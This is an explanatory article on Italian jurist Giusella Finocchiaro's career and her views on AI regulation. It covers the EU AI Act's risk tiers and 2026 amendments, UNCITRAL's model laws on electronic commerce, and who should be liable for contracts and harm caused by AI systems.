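# Giusella Finocchiaro on AI law and the EU AI Act in Italy

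## Who is Giusella Finocchiaro, and what has she done for lawmakers?

Giusella Finocchiaro is an Italian jurist and professor of private law and of internet and AI law at the University of Bologna. She founded a law firm with offices in Milan and Bologna, and chaired the United Nations working group on electronic commerce from 2014 to 2022. She has also advised Italian ministries on data protection, AI in the news media and AI at work.

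Finocchiaro took her law degree at Bologna in 1987 and a doctorate at the European University Institute in Florence in 1996. The University of Bologna's *Curriculum vitæ et studiorum* dates her first research post there to 1997 and her full professorship to 2008. *Giusella D. Finocchiaro* (2026), from the insurance group Unipol, dates the professorship to 1997, but the university's chronology is more detailed and probably more reliable. In 2001 she founded her firm, which specialises in new technologies, privacy, e-commerce and electronic signatures. She has been a director of Unipol Assicurazioni since October 2024, after two years on the board of its subsidiary UnipolSai, and is also a director of Humanitas University. From 2015 to 2023 she chaired the Fondazione del Monte di Bologna e Ravenna, a banking foundation.

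So she writes as a practising lawyer as well as a scholar. Her firm works in the fields she comments on, and an insurer has a stake in who pays when a machine causes harm. Neither fact counts against her arguments, but both are useful for readers to know. The University of Bologna's short biography, *Professoressa Giusella Finocchiaro*, lists two recent books: the textbook *Diritto dell'intelligenza artificiale* ("The law of artificial intelligence"), whose second edition came out in 2025, and *Intelligenza artificiale. Quali regole?* ("Artificial intelligence: which rules?", 2024), on how to regulate the technology.

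### The European laws she writes about

Two European Union laws recur in her work, and both are regulations. A regulation is law in every member state as soon as it applies. The Italian parliament does not have to pass a law to bring it into effect, and cannot change it. (A directive sets a goal, and each state writes its own law to reach it.) A regulation still usually leaves some tasks to the states, such as naming the authority that will enforce it.

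The GDPR, Regulation (EU) 2016/679, is the older of the two. It is the EU's general law on personal data, meaning information about any identifiable person, and has applied since May 2018. Anyone who processes such data needs a legal ground, and people have the right to see, correct and sometimes erase the data held about them. Under the principle of accountability, organisations must choose suitable safeguards themselves and be able to show that they did. In Italy the Garante, an independent data protection authority, enforces the GDPR and can impose fines.

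The rules on children's consent show how European and national law fit together. The GDPR sets 16 as the age at which a child can agree alone to an online service's use of personal data, but lets each state lower it to as little as 13. Italy chose 14. The *Legge 23 settembre 2025* (2025), or Law 132/2025, is Italy's national law on AI. It uses the same age, so children under 14 need a parent's consent to use AI technologies. It refers to the GDPR and Italy's data protection code for the conditions of that consent.

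The second regulation is the AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The European Commission proposed it in April 2021, the Union adopted it in June 2024, and it entered into force on 1 August 2024. The Italian government's *Relazione tecnica* (2026), a paper that accompanies a draft decree on AI, describes four classes of system by risk: unacceptable, high, limited, and minimal or none. The AI Act bans unacceptable-risk systems, including those used for "social scoring" of citizens. High-risk systems may go on the market only if they meet detailed requirements. Limited-risk systems are mostly subject to disclosure duties, such as telling people that they are talking to a machine, and systems with minimal or no risk are largely unregulated. Two existing agencies supervise AI in Italy, AgID for digital administration and ACN for cybersecurity.

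### Working Group IV

Finocchiaro joined the digital signature experts of the United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) in 1997. She became Italy's representative in its Working Group IV, which handles electronic commerce, in 2011 and the group's chair in 2014. UNCITRAL drafts texts to bring the commercial laws of different countries closer together. The working group's state delegations normally meet twice a year, in New York and Vienna, for about a week each time. They discuss drafts from the secretariat until they reach a consensus, and the full Commission then adopts the result. Because the chair steers the debate towards wording that every delegation can accept, the group's texts are not her own work in the way that her articles are.

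Much of the group's output consists of model laws, which are templates for statutes. A model law binds nobody until a parliament enacts it, and the parliament may alter it first. It becomes more useful as more countries copy it, because a document valid in one of them is then more likely to be valid in another. *Adoption by the UNCITRAL of the Model Law*, a notice from her firm, Studio Legale Finocchiaro, lists three texts from her time as chair, two of them model laws.

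The first is the 2017 Model Law on Electronic Transferable Records. It deals with documents such as the bill of lading, which a carrier issues for a cargo. Whoever holds the original paper can claim the goods, so a trader can sell a cargo still at sea by handing over the paper, and a bank can take it as security for a loan. This works because there is only one original. A computer file can be copied perfectly any number of times, so having a copy doesn't prove a right to the goods.

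The model law avoids this problem by basing its requirements on what possession of the paper achieved. An electronic record can replace the paper if a reliable method identifies it as the single operative record, keeps it under the exclusive control of an identifiable person, and protects its contents from unauthorised change. Transferring control then has the same legal effect as handing over the paper. The model law does not prescribe the method, so a central registry or a distributed ledger may qualify.

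According to the firm, the G7 endorsed this text and many countries, some of them European, have adopted it. Finocchiaro shares the credit for it with others, though. The list of meetings in UNCITRAL's *Working Group IV* shows that the group took up transferable records in October 2011, more than two years before she became chair, and was still revising the draft in late 2016.

The second text, the Notes on the Main Issues of Cloud Computing Contracts, is a more modest document that creates no rights. It is a checklist for parties to a contract for remote computing and storage: where the data will be stored, who may have access to them, who bears the loss if the service fails, and how the customer gets the data back when the contract ends. It is most useful to a customer who is offered a provider's standard terms and does not know what they leave out.

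A model law on identity management and trust services, and their recognition across borders, followed in 2022. Identity management means the methods for establishing someone's identity online. Trust services provide evidence of particular qualities of electronic data, such as a signature for its origin, a time stamp for its date, or an electronic seal for its integrity. Under the model law, a court may not deny legal effect to such a service merely because it is electronic. A foreign service has the same legal effect as a domestic one if it is at least as reliable, so a company does not have to prove its identity again in each country where it trades.

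The working group had difficulty agreeing on this. In 2017 Russia, the United States, the United Kingdom and a group of European states that included Italy submitted proposals, and in 2020 the United States asked the working group in a paper to reconsider its approach. Finocchiaro's firm calls the outcome the first international text on digital identity. She also chaired the group's April 2022 session. Studio Legale Finocchiaro's *UNCITRAL Working Group on Electronic Commerce* announced that the group would take up AI and automation in contracting at that session.

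### Technological neutrality

All of this work follows a drafting principle called technological neutrality, under which a law states its aim and leaves the technical means open. Electronic signatures are the standard example, and they were Finocchiaro's first subject. She ran research projects on them at Bologna in 2000 and 2002–2003, and in 2001 she helped the Russian government draft legislation on them.

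A handwritten signature identifies the signer and shows that the signer approves the document. In the 1990s, legislators could extend this to computers by specifying either a technique or the purpose a signature must serve. Italy specified a technique in a 1997 decree that recognised the "digital signature" and defined it by a pair of cryptographic keys, a secret one for signing and a public one for checking. UNCITRAL specified the purpose in its 1996 Model Law on Electronic Commerce, which accepts any method that identifies the signer and indicates approval, provided it is reliable enough for the occasion.

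Under the first kind of law, a better way of signing has no secure legal standing until parliament amends the statute. Until then, the firms that sell the named technique are protected from competition. Under the second kind, a new method, such as a code sent to a phone or a signature traced on a tablet, can qualify immediately.

Under a neutral rule, however, a judge decides whether a method was "reliable enough" only after a dispute has started, while a trader wants to know on the day of signing. European law therefore combines neutral and technology-specific rules. No court may reject an electronic signature just for being electronic, but only a "qualified" signature, which meets set technical conditions, automatically counts as equal to a handwritten one. Finocchiaro's later criticism of AI rules rests on the argument for neutrality, that a statute tied to one technology becomes outdated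 as fast as the technology does.

### Advising Italian ministries

Finocchiaro's most concrete contribution to Italian law was chairing the working group that the Justice Ministry set up to draft legislative decree 101 of 10 August 2018, which adapted Italy's 2003 data protection code to the GDPR. The GDPR applied directly, but parts of the code overlapped or clashed with it, so Parliament told the government to resolve this by decree. The decree removed or rewrote the provisions that the GDPR had displaced. It also made choices that the GDPR leaves to member states, such as setting 14 as the age at which children can consent to the use of their data. The rest of the code remains in force, so Italian companies still have to read both texts. The decree came late, about eleven weeks after the GDPR began to apply.

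In autumn 2023, Finocchiaro joined a commission on AI and the news media at the Department for Information and Publishing, part of the prime minister's office. Studio Legale Finocchiaro's *AI and media* lists her as a member under its first chair, former prime minister Giuliano Amato. Paolo Benanti, a Franciscan theologian, replaced Amato in January 2024, as ANSA's *Father Benanti new president of AI Commission* (2024) reported. Between November 2023 and January 2024, the commission heard from newspaper publishers, journalists' organisations, Google, Meta and Microsoft.

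The *Relazione sull'attività svolta*, the Commissione intelligenza artificiale per l'informazione's report to the government, proposed that Italy pass a law obliging AI developers to keep an up-to-date register of the copyrighted news content on which they train their systems. The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to publish only a summary of training content, so the register would have added a national duty to the European one. The report also proposed a national authority or agency for AI.

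It is less clear how much of this became law. Alberto Barachini, the undersecretary responsible for publishing, told Adnkronos in 2024 that the report had gone into the AI bill then before the Senate, and mentioned copyright, transparency about AI-made content and a new deepfake offence. He was describing the work of a body he had set up himself. Law 132/2025 designated AgID and ACN as the authorities instead of creating a single new body. The report was also a collective work, so its proposals cannot be attributed to Finocchiaro personally without other evidence.

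The report also opens with the statement that technology is never neutral. The commission meant that a tool's effects depend on who uses it and why. This is consistent with the principle of technological neutrality behind the electronic signature rules, because that neutrality is a property of laws.

Her newest post is at the Labour Ministry's observatory on the adoption of AI at work, which Law 132/2025 created. Ministero del Lavoro (2025) set out the observatory's structure in a decree of December 2025. The Ministero del Lavoro's *D.M. N.51/2026* (2026) puts Finocchiaro on one of its four scientific committees, the one for working conditions and workers' rights, for three years and without pay. Biographies say only that she is a member of its "scientific committee". Her committee has to monitor the AI Act's high-risk systems in particular, along with software that manages or monitors staff.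 It reports at least every six months to a steering committee, which decides the observatory's priorities.

The minister said on 27 February 2026 that she would sign the appointments the following Monday, according to Prima Pagina News' *Intelligenza Artificiale e Lavoro* (2026). The ministry had already adopted its guidelines on AI in the workplace in December 2025, so they are not the committee's work. The Ministero del Lavoro's *Decreto ministeriale 17 dicembre 2025 n. 180* (2025) makes the observatory responsible for updating them.

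### The national AI strategy

Despite her many posts, Finocchiaro is not listed among the drafters of Italy's national AI strategy for 2024–2026. AgID's *Strategia italiana per l'intelligenza artificiale 2024-2026* (2024) prints no list of authors in its opening or closing pages, but the agency named them elsewhere. AgID's *Intelligenza Artificiale* (2023), a November press release, introduced a committee of thirteen experts under the computer scientist Gianluigi Greco. When the final text came out in July 2024, AgID (2024) listed fourteen, adding Antonio Teti. Finocchiaro is on neither list, nor is she among the nineteen people whom AgID's *Determinazione direttoriale* appointed to the technical secretariat, which prepared the committee's documents. Her university biography doesn't mention a role in the strategy either.

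The media commission and the strategy committee are easy to confuse because both belonged to the prime minister's office and worked in the same months, and Benanti sat on both. Festival dell'Economia's *Giusella Finocchiaro*, a speaker's profile, calls her a member of "the AI Commission" of that office, which must mean the media commission. L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Algoritmi* (2024) pointed out at the time that the media commission answered to the department for publishing and the strategy committee to the department for digital transformation.

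In May 2026 the government appointed a new committee to update the strategy for 2026–2028. The decree (Presidenza del Consiglio dei Ministri, 2026) names thirteen members, including two law professors from Milan-Bicocca and Rebecca Montanari of the University of Bologna. Finocchiaro is not among them, but the decree allows the government to add members later.

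## What does she think of the AI Act's risk-based design?

Finocchiaro gives the EU credit for tackling AI but thinks it chose the wrong design. She would rather have a few principles, with firms answerable for how they apply them, than a statute that defines dangerous uses in advance and sets rules for each. She makes most of her case in two articles about the Commission's 2021 proposal. *La proposta di regolamento sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2022) is the written version of a talk she gave in Venice in November 2021. *La regolazione dell'intelligenza artificiale* appeared later in 2022. The law changed a good deal between the proposal and its adoption in 2024, and some of her criticisms apply to the final version more than others.

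### One law for AI, or rules for each use

In *The regulation of artificial intelligence*, the English version of the second article, Finocchiaro (2023) starts with the choice between regulating AI as a whole, with the same rules for hospitals and banks (horizontal regulation), and regulating its effects in particular fields. She thinks the choice depends on the law's purpose. Some lawmakers want new rules for a new phenomenon, while others only want to remove the legal obstacles to using it.

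The international bodies she worked with leaned towards rules for particular fields. On 6 and 7 May 2019 UNCITRAL held a workshop in Rome with UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute that works to harmonise private law. The participants considered whether international rules were needed for AI, distributed ledgers or smart contracts, which are programs that carry out an agreement automatically. According to Finocchiaro, they concluded that lawmakers should adapt existing instruments and add a few simple rules to help the technology develop in certain sectors. They thought new rules desirable in only a few areas, including liability for harm. She suggests that similar reasoning could apply to health care, public administration, the courts, criminal law and copyright.

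The workshop gives little support to that extension. Its participants were thinking about commerce, where the usual problem is an old rule, such as a requirement to use paper documents, that blocks a useful transaction. With police use of face recognition, the question is whether to allow it at all.

In *Intelligenza artificiale, una sfida trans-oceanica e la corsa contro il tempo*, a newspaper article of September 2023, Finocchiaro and Pollicino used an old lawyers' joke about whether horses need their own law, or the law of animals will do, to discuss whether AI needs new law. They argued that courts can apply existing rules to most questions about AI, and that only a few, such as who counts as the author of a machine-made picture, call for a new model.

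Finocchiaro explains the EU's choice of a horizontal law mainly by geopolitics. The Commission wrote of preserving the EU's "technological leadership", and she replies that there is none to preserve. According to European Investment Bank figures she cites, the United States and China account for 80% of yearly world investment in AI and blockchain, and Europe for 7%. So, in her view, the EU competes by making rules that it hopes other countries will copy (the "Brussels effect"). The proposal covered companies outside the EU if anyone used their systems' output inside it. Within the EU, it was also meant to stop each member state from writing its own AI law.

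She calls this strategic value the proposal's "real basis". That is probably too strong, because preventing 27 different AI laws is a practical reason for a single regulation even if no foreign government copies it. Her worry that a model nobody else adopts would isolate Europe is more persuasive. For that reason, she wanted as much effort to go into cooperation with other regions.

### Who decides what is risky

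Finocchiaro describes three tiers of risk in the proposal. The Italian government counts four because it splits the lowest tier in two. Besides social scoring, the banned top tier included subliminal techniques that distort people's behaviour and harm them, systems that exploit the weaknesses of children or disabled people, and live face recognition by police in public places. The proposal made exceptions to the ban on police face recognition, for instance to find missing children or prevent a terrorist attack, and she warned that exceptions drawn too widely could undo the ban.

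Most of the proposal dealt with the next tier, high-risk systems. Some were safety components of products that already needed an outside inspection. Others were for sensitive uses listed in an annex, including hiring, school admissions, credit scoring, public benefits, border control and the courts. Their makers had to assess them before sale and attach the CE mark, which toys and machinery also carry. In the lowest tier, the disclosure duties included labelling deepfakes, and the proposal encouraged voluntary codes of conduct.

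Her main objection is that the legislator decides how risky each kind of AI system is. The GDPR also works by managing risk, but it leaves the assessment to the "controller", the person or organisation that decides why and how to process personal data. Under the GDPR's accountability principle, the controller can revise the safeguards as circumstances change. Finocchiaro points out that older data protection law mistakenly prescribed the same solution for everyone, and that accountability was the remedy. She thought the AI proposal repeated the mistake and would govern future systems from the perspective of the present.

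A hypothetical example, not Finocchiaro's own, shows the difference. A start-up in Bologna with eight employees sells a program that reads CVs and ranks applicants, and a supermarket chain uses it to choose whom to interview.

Under the GDPR the chain, as the controller, has most of the duties. It needs a legal ground for using the data, must tell applicants about the ranking, and must assess the likely effect on them before it starts. As a rule it can't leave the decision to the program alone. The chain can largely choose how to meet these duties, but it has to justify its choices if the Garante investigates. It might, for example, have a recruiter reread every tenth rejected CV, or ask the start-up for rejection rates by sex and age.

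Under the AI Act the program is high-risk because recruitment is on the list, however careful its makers have been. The start-up must manage the program's risks for as long as it is in use, examine the training data for bias, write technical documentation, and build in automatic logs and a way for a person to supervise it. It must also certify the program, register it in an EU database and report serious incidents. The chain, which has fewer duties, must follow the instructions, monitor how the program performs, stop using it if it appears dangerous, and tell applicants about the program. The GDPR still applies to both companies.

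Finocchiaro is right about who decides, and the paperwork would certainly be a noticeable burden for a company of eight people. But she overlooks an advantage of the AI Act. Under the GDPR alone, the chain and each of the start-up's other customers have to assess a program that they can't see inside and that its maker understands far better. The contrast between the two laws is also less sharp than she suggests. The legislator chooses the risk class, but the start-up still identifies the risks of its own product, decides how to reduce them and, for a recruitment tool, certifies the result without an outside inspector.

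### How rigid is the adopted law?

The adopted text is more flexible than the proposal. Article 7 lets the Commission add, change or remove uses on the high-risk list without a new law, although Parliament or the member states can object. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it poses no significant risk, for example because it only does a narrow procedural task. A program that only puts CVs into a standard format could qualify, but one that ranks applicants could not, because the exemption never covers systems that profile people. Providers who rely on the exemption make the assessment themselves and must document it, which is close to accountability. The adopted definition of AI is also more technologically neutral, because it drops the proposal's list of programming techniques that counted as AI.

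However, the Commission can add uses only within the eight areas already on the list. Covering a danger in any other area, or adding a ban, would require a new law.

General-purpose models are the best evidence for Finocchiaro's view. These models, such as those behind chatbots, can do many different tasks, so a scheme that sorts systems by intended use has no obvious place for them. The 2021 proposal had no rules on them. Parliament and the Council added a chapter during the negotiations, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing by its research service. Besides the summary of training content, developers must produce technical documentation. Those with the most powerful models must also test for large-scale risks and reduce them. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. Such figures date quickly, which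 is evidently why the legislators allowed the Commission to change this one.

### Small firms, standards and remedies

Finocchiaro argued that companies would bear the costs of certificates, notices and documentation regardless of their size. Large companies would cope, but start-ups, small firms and researchers, of which Italy has many, would struggle. Her claim that the proposal treated companies of all sizes equally was overstated even in 2022, because it reduced assessment fees for small providers and scaled the required quality management to a firm's size, as she mentions in her own footnotes.

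The adopted law does more for small firms. Article 62 gives them priority in regulatory sandboxes, where companies test new systems under supervision, and requires training and advice for them. Other articles allow them simpler documentation and cap their fines at a lower level. Still, a start-up with a high-risk product has the same basic duties as a multinational. Neither of her articles gives a figure for the cost of meeting those duties.

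Her criticism of the Act's reliance on technical standards still applies. The law requires, for instance, an "appropriate" level of accuracy, and private standards organisations decide what that means in practice. A company that follows their standards is presumed to comply with the law. Finocchiaro objected that this gives these organisations considerable power to make rules, and that certification against their standards can't by itself protect fundamental rights. The adopted text keeps the arrangement, though the Commission may write its own specifications if the standards fail to appear. The standards were late, and the Commission gave this as a reason for postponing the high-risk rules.

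This objection is in some tension with her wish for less detailed statutes. If the law states only the aim, someone else has to supply the detail, such as a standards body, a regulator or a judge. She would presumably leave it to the firm itself, subject to review by a judge. That is coherent, but a small company may well prefer a published standard to years of doubt about whether it guessed correctly.

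She wrote that the proposal gave people no new individual or collective remedies and left them with those in the GDPR. The version Parliament approved in June 2023 went further. Finocchiaro, Paolucci and Pollicino (2023), in *Intelligenza artificiale e diritti individuali a perimetro ancora incerto*, saw a chance of protection in it but still called the scope of individual rights uncertain.

The final law partly meets the objection. Article 85 lets anyone complain to the supervising authority about a breach. Under Article 86, a person seriously affected by a decision can ask for an explanation of a high-risk system's role in it. Consumer associations can also bring collective actions. None of this gives the rejected applicant compensation or the job, and the right to an explanation applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide one. Simoncini (2025), a law professor writing in the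 *BioLaw Journal*, considers the AI Act's duty of human oversight weaker than the GDPR's right not to be subject to fully automated decisions. On this point Finocchiaro complains that the law does too little, so she isn't simply a deregulator.

Her article with Pollicino supports the same conclusion. It reported an appeal by more than 120 European professors, including Finocchiaro, Pollicino or both, for public institutions and private companies to assess the effect on fundamental rights before using AI. These assessments would have meant more paperwork. The adopted duty covers public bodies, private providers of public services, and some uses in credit and insurance, so it would not apply to the supermarket chain in the example.

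### Fear as a cause of bad law

Finocchiaro thinks legislators write this way out of fear. People can't easily predict what a machine-learning system will do, and science fiction supplies frightening possibilities. A fearful legislator, she argues, wants to control everything and so writes detailed rules that fit the technology as it is today. As evidence, she cites a 2017 European Parliament resolution that quoted Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics.

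One resolution is weak evidence, and EU product safety law offers a more ordinary explanation. The EU has regulated product safety for decades through essential requirements, conformity assessments, technical standards and the CE mark, and the Commission applied the same template to AI. That template accounts for much of the Act's detail, though fear may explain why politicians wanted a law quickly.

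She returns to the theory in her short book for general readers, *Intelligenza artificiale. Quali regole?*, which il Mulino published in 2024. According to Scalera's *I.A.: il "complesso di Frankenstein" e l'urgenza di regolare* (2024), the book traces the urge to regulate to a fear that technology will overpower its makers. The vocabulary of AI makes this fear worse, because describing systems as having "hallucinations", answering like "oracles" and obeying "spells" encourages lawyers to think of software as a being.

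The book then separates what to regulate from how to regulate it. On what to regulate, Finocchiaro observes that the AI Act sets out to cover all AI but "ends up" governing specific applications, because everything depends on how uses are classified. On how to regulate, she argues that a general law on AI should move from rules to principles that are broad enough to last, such as transparency, non-discrimination and human oversight. She concludes by repeating the criticisms from her articles and warning that Europe may get a more bureaucratic market without better protection of rights.

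The book's reviews were friendly. The international lawyer Gabriele Della Morte, writing in the magazine *il Mulino* (2024), recommended it as an introduction and thought the discussion of what and how to regulate was its most interesting part. He agreed with her that "machine learning" is a better term than "intelligence". He also insisted that lawyers' confusion about the technology must not become an excuse for having no rules, and noted that the Commission can amend the high-risk list. Scalera, in the legal journal *Giustizia Insieme*, set out her objections without disputing any of them. He repeated that every business would have the same duties whatever its size, although Parliament had by then approved the measures for small firms. He also described the United States and China as moving towards principles close to Europe's, citing President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which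 President Trump revoked in January 2025.

Sabino Cassese, a former judge of Italy's Constitutional Court, reviewed the book for *Il Sole 24 Ore* in April 2024. IRPA, a research institute on public administration, introduced his review by saying the book offers questions and "some possible answers". That description is fair, since a call for principles leaves open who will enforce them and how.

### Simplification and the 2026 amendments

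By April 2025 the book was in its third reprint, and Finocchiaro had moved from criticising the law to calling for its revision. Her firm, Studio Legale Finocchiaro, lists an article she wrote that month whose title refers to Europe's duty to simplify. In a December article, available on the firm's website, she called for strategy and vision in European lawmaking.

By then, Kroet (2025) reported for Euronews, the Commission was planning "targeted amendments" to the AI Act, which large technology companies and the US administration had been criticising. On 19 November 2025 it proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package that would also amend the GDPR and other digital laws. The AI part went ahead separately so that it could take effect before August 2026, when most of the high-risk rules were due to take effect (White & Case, *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*). It became Regulation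 (EU) 2026/1744, in force since 27 July 2026. Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the rest of the package that summer.

The amendments leave the risk tiers in place, and their largest change is to the dates. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) lists new bans, a wider legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, and a larger enforcement role for the Commission's AI Office. *EU AI Act implementation*, from the AI research project ALFIE, also lists simpler duties for smaller organisations. The new bans cover sexual deepfakes of people who have not consented and AI-generated images of child abuse. They took effect on 2 December 2026, according to AKOS, the Slovenian communications regulator.

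| Rules | Original date | Date now |
|---|---|---|
| General-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
| New bans on sexual deepfakes and child abuse images | None | 2 December 2026 |
| Marking of AI-made content, for systems on the market before August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Listed high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

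In *Ridurre le norme non equivale a indebolire i diritti*, written for *Il Sole 24 Ore* in May after negotiators had settled the AI part of the package, Finocchiaro (2026) found adjustments but nothing substantially new. She wrote that the mountain had given birth to a mouse. She did welcome one proposal in the rest of the package, a single point for reporting security incidents.

She gives two reasons why simplifying is hard. People confuse it with deregulation and so distrust every attempt, although rights depend on the quality of the rules, not their number. Lawyers also want a specific rule for every situation, because that spares them the risk of interpreting a general one. She admits, awkwardly for her own argument, that accountability, the principle she had contrasted favourably with the AI Act, now seems to her lost among recommendations, guidelines and codes. If organisations responded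 to the freedom of the GDPR by asking for instructions, a principles-based AI law might well have accumulated just as much guidance. The AI Act is already acquiring some. The law firm Paul, Weiss notes that the Commission has issued draft guidelines on which systems count as high-risk.

Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, reached a similar conclusion from a similar starting point. She thinks the AI Act is too demanding on high-risk systems, and she calls the amendments "more cosmetic than real", a way for Brussels to gain time. Postponing the duties does leave them unchanged. But Raposo's complaint doesn't identify which duties should be removed, and Finocchiaro's article names no provision of the Act that she would repeal, so it is hard to tell whether Finocchiaro's simplification would leave rights intact.

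Opponents of loosening the law focus first on who is asking for it. De Minico (2025), in *Un esubero di regole che non giova al mercato*, accepts that Europe has too many rules and blames national governments for adding their own. But she argues that simplification is not fair if industry lobbies dictate it. In Alfieri's *European rules an added value also for companies*, Brando Benifei, who helped to steer the AI Act through Parliament, disputes large foreign companies' claim that unclear regulation keeps new products out of Europe. He says the applications are blocked because of a dispute over the Digital Markets Act, a competition law. Benifei is defending his own work, but his opponents can't cite experience of the high-risk rules either, because those rules have never applied.

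The delay will also matter after it ends, because high-risk systems already on the market when the rules begin to apply are mostly exempt until their makers change the design significantly. The later date applies to AI used in employment, according to National Law Review. If the Bologna start-up sells its program before December 2027 and doesn't significantly change the design, the supermarket's applicants may have to rely on the GDPR for years afterwards.

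## Who does she think should answer for an AI system's contracts and for the harm it causes?

The AI Act provides for fines but does not specify who must compensate a person harmed by an AI system. Finocchiaro was writing about related problems long before the Act. An early, narrower one was who is responsible when a computer program concludes a contract by itself.

### Contracts made by software

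In the 1990s, financial markets widely adopted programs that matched offers to buy and sell by price, date and time, and concluded the contracts automatically. Lawyers called these programs "software agents". A contract requires two parties to agree, but nobody had chosen these particular deals, and the traders might learn of them only afterwards. Lawyers disagreed about whose agreement the program expressed and who bore the loss when it malfunctioned.

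In 2002 the Italian law journal *Contratto e impresa* published two articles on software agents. Giovanni Sartor, a legal theorist, asked in his title whether they were new legal subjects, and Finocchiaro asked in hers whether contracts concluded through them were a false legal problem. According to Chantal Bomprezzi's chapter in *Il diritto digitale* (2026), edited by Palmirani, Sartor and colleagues, the prevailing view was that such a program merely transmits its user's will. On this view, users accept the risk of a malfunction when they choose to trade this way, and the other party may rely on the program's declarations. Finocchiaro later listed her article alongside those opposing legal personality for software.

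The argument for a separate status is based on the software's autonomy. A program that follows fixed instructions can be treated as a tool, but one that negotiates may agree to terms its user never considered. Treating those terms as the user's decision is then a fiction, and it is harsh on the user if the program goes badly wrong. Finocchiaro cites Sartor and the legal philosopher Ugo Pagallo in connection with one possible solution, giving the software its own assets.

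Suppose a wholesaler's program orders 10,000 crates of oranges when 1,000 would have been normal. If the program counts as a tool, the wholesaler must pay for all of them unless it can annul the contract for mistake, which Italian law allows when the mistake was essential and the other side could have recognised it. If the program counts as a representative that exceeded its authority, the wholesaler owes nothing, and the seller has to claim against the program, which has no assets.

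UNCITRAL treated the program as a tool. A paper for Working Group IV's March 2002 session rejected the comparison between an automated system and a sales agent. As a general principle, whoever has a computer programmed on their behalf should answer for the messages it generates.

The group returned to the subject in April 2022, during Finocchiaro's last year as chair, and did the drafting after she had left. UNCITRAL's list of papers includes draft provisions for the October 2023 session and a draft guide for legislators for the November 2024 session.

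The result is the Model Law on Automated Contracting. Under Article 7, an automated system's action counts as the action of the person who uses the system for that purpose. States can also adopt an optional rule that stops the other party from relying on an action the user could not reasonably have expected, if the other party knew or should have known this. A seller who normally received orders for 1,000 crates might well lose under that rule if the buyer's system ordered a very different quantity.

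All this works for contracts because both sides chose to do business through a machine. It does not carry over to accidents, because a pedestrian run over by a machine made no such choice.

### Why not make the AI system a legal person?

For accidents, the European Parliament once suggested a more radical answer. In a resolution of February 2017 it asked the Commission to consider creating a legal status for robots in the long term. At least the most sophisticated autonomous robots could then be "electronic persons", responsible for compensating any damage they caused. (One of Finocchiaro's 2022 articles attributes the idea to the Commission, but the resolution it cites is the Parliament's.)

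Finocchiaro's argument against the idea that software could hold rights and duties builds on her complaint about the vocabulary of AI. The word "intelligence" is itself a metaphor. Software behaves as if it were intelligent when it produces results that a person would need intelligence to produce. A lawyer who forgets this has partly accepted the idea before anyone has argued for it.

She accepts that legal metaphors can be useful. Like the jurist Francesco Galgano, she thinks it is very useful to call a company a person, even though only human beings really act. Saying that a company owns a factory is far simpler than spelling out the rights of 5,000 shareholders against each other and every creditor. She would therefore judge a new kind of legal person by whether it would help the law deal with the problem. She wants lawmakers to make that choice deliberately, not by accident through the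 words they use.

In her view, an AI system fails the test. It has no assets, so a victim who won a case against it would collect nothing. Someone could set money aside for it, but a fund could compensate victims just as well without an artificial person to own it. Italy, for example, already has a fund that pays people injured by unidentified or uninsured drivers, and it did not need to make cars legal persons to create it. Legal personality would complicate the law for no gain and leave open what she regards as the real question, how to decide who bears the loss.

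The best case for electronic personality uses the same comparison with companies. A new company also has no assets until its shareholders provide some, so a robot's lack of assets isn't a decisive objection. The law could require anyone who markets an autonomous robot to register it and give it capital or insurance. Victims could then sue one defendant without working out whether the designer, the maker or the user was at fault, and investors would know the most they could lose. Finocchiaro herself cites David Vladeck, an American law professor who favours both legal personality for autonomous machines and strict liability, meaning liability without fault.

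Her argument that personality is unnecessary still holds despite this, because a statute can give victims a single defendant by naming the operator, and it can cap what the operator owes. The cap is a reason for caution in any case, since if a robot with €100,000 causes €1 million of harm, the victims bear the other €900,000. Bonamini (2026), in *Criteri di rischio e regole di responsabilità nell'utilizzo dell'intelligenza artificiale*, makes the related point that human beings would still have to supply the assets under proposals to treat software like a person who lacks legal capacity.

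The Parliament itself changed its position in a resolution of October 2020, which ruled out legal personality for AI systems and proposed that operators answer for the harm those systems cause. Liability would be strict for high-risk systems, while operators of other systems could avoid it by proving that they were not at fault.

### Liability without fault

Finocchiaro published her own alternative the same year, in the article *Intelligenza artificiale e responsabilità* ("Artificial intelligence and liability"). In Bomprezzi's account, her approach decides in advance who carries the risk, instead of looking for intent, negligence or error after the event. Whoever benefits from using an AI system must take the most suitable precautions and be able to prove it. This applies the GDPR's accountability principle to the law of damages. In 2022 Finocchiaro wrote that the new model should drop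 subjective elements entirely and allocate risk. She refers to Guido Calabresi, who wrote in 1961 about "enterprise liability", which makes a business pay for the accidents its activity causes.

A hypothetical accident, not one of Finocchiaro's own examples, shows the difference this could make. A courier company's delivery robot, blinded by low sun, hits a pedestrian in Bologna and breaks her hip. The injury costs her €40,000 in lost earnings and medical bills. One company built the robot, and another supplied its obstacle-detection software.

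If liability depends on fault, the pedestrian must show that one of the three companies was careless and that its carelessness caused the collision. She needs the robot's records and an expert to interpret them, and each company will probably blame the others. She gets no compensation if all three followed good practice.

If the courier is strictly liable, the injured woman has to prove only that its robot hit her and what the injury cost. The courier or its insurer pays her the €40,000 and may then try to recover some of it, without involving her, from the companies that made the robot and its software.

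With a compensation fund, the injured person doesn't have to sue anyone. She shows the fund that a robot injured her and receives a payment, perhaps on a fixed scale. If Italy had 2,000 such robots and they caused ten accidents like this a year, the fund would need €400,000, or €200 per robot, plus its running costs. But a careful courier would pay the same €200 per robot as a careless one, unless the fund adjusted the charge to each company's record.

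Finocchiaro's model rules out ordinary fault liability, but it is compatible with both strict liability and a fund. The courier, the manufacturer and the software supplier all profit from the robot, so a rule that charges whoever benefits doesn't determine which of them pays. Her 2022 account of the model doesn't specify how to divide liability, set a cap on it or require insurance. It also leaves unclear whether the model covers losses other than injury and damage, such as missing out on a job because of a biased program.

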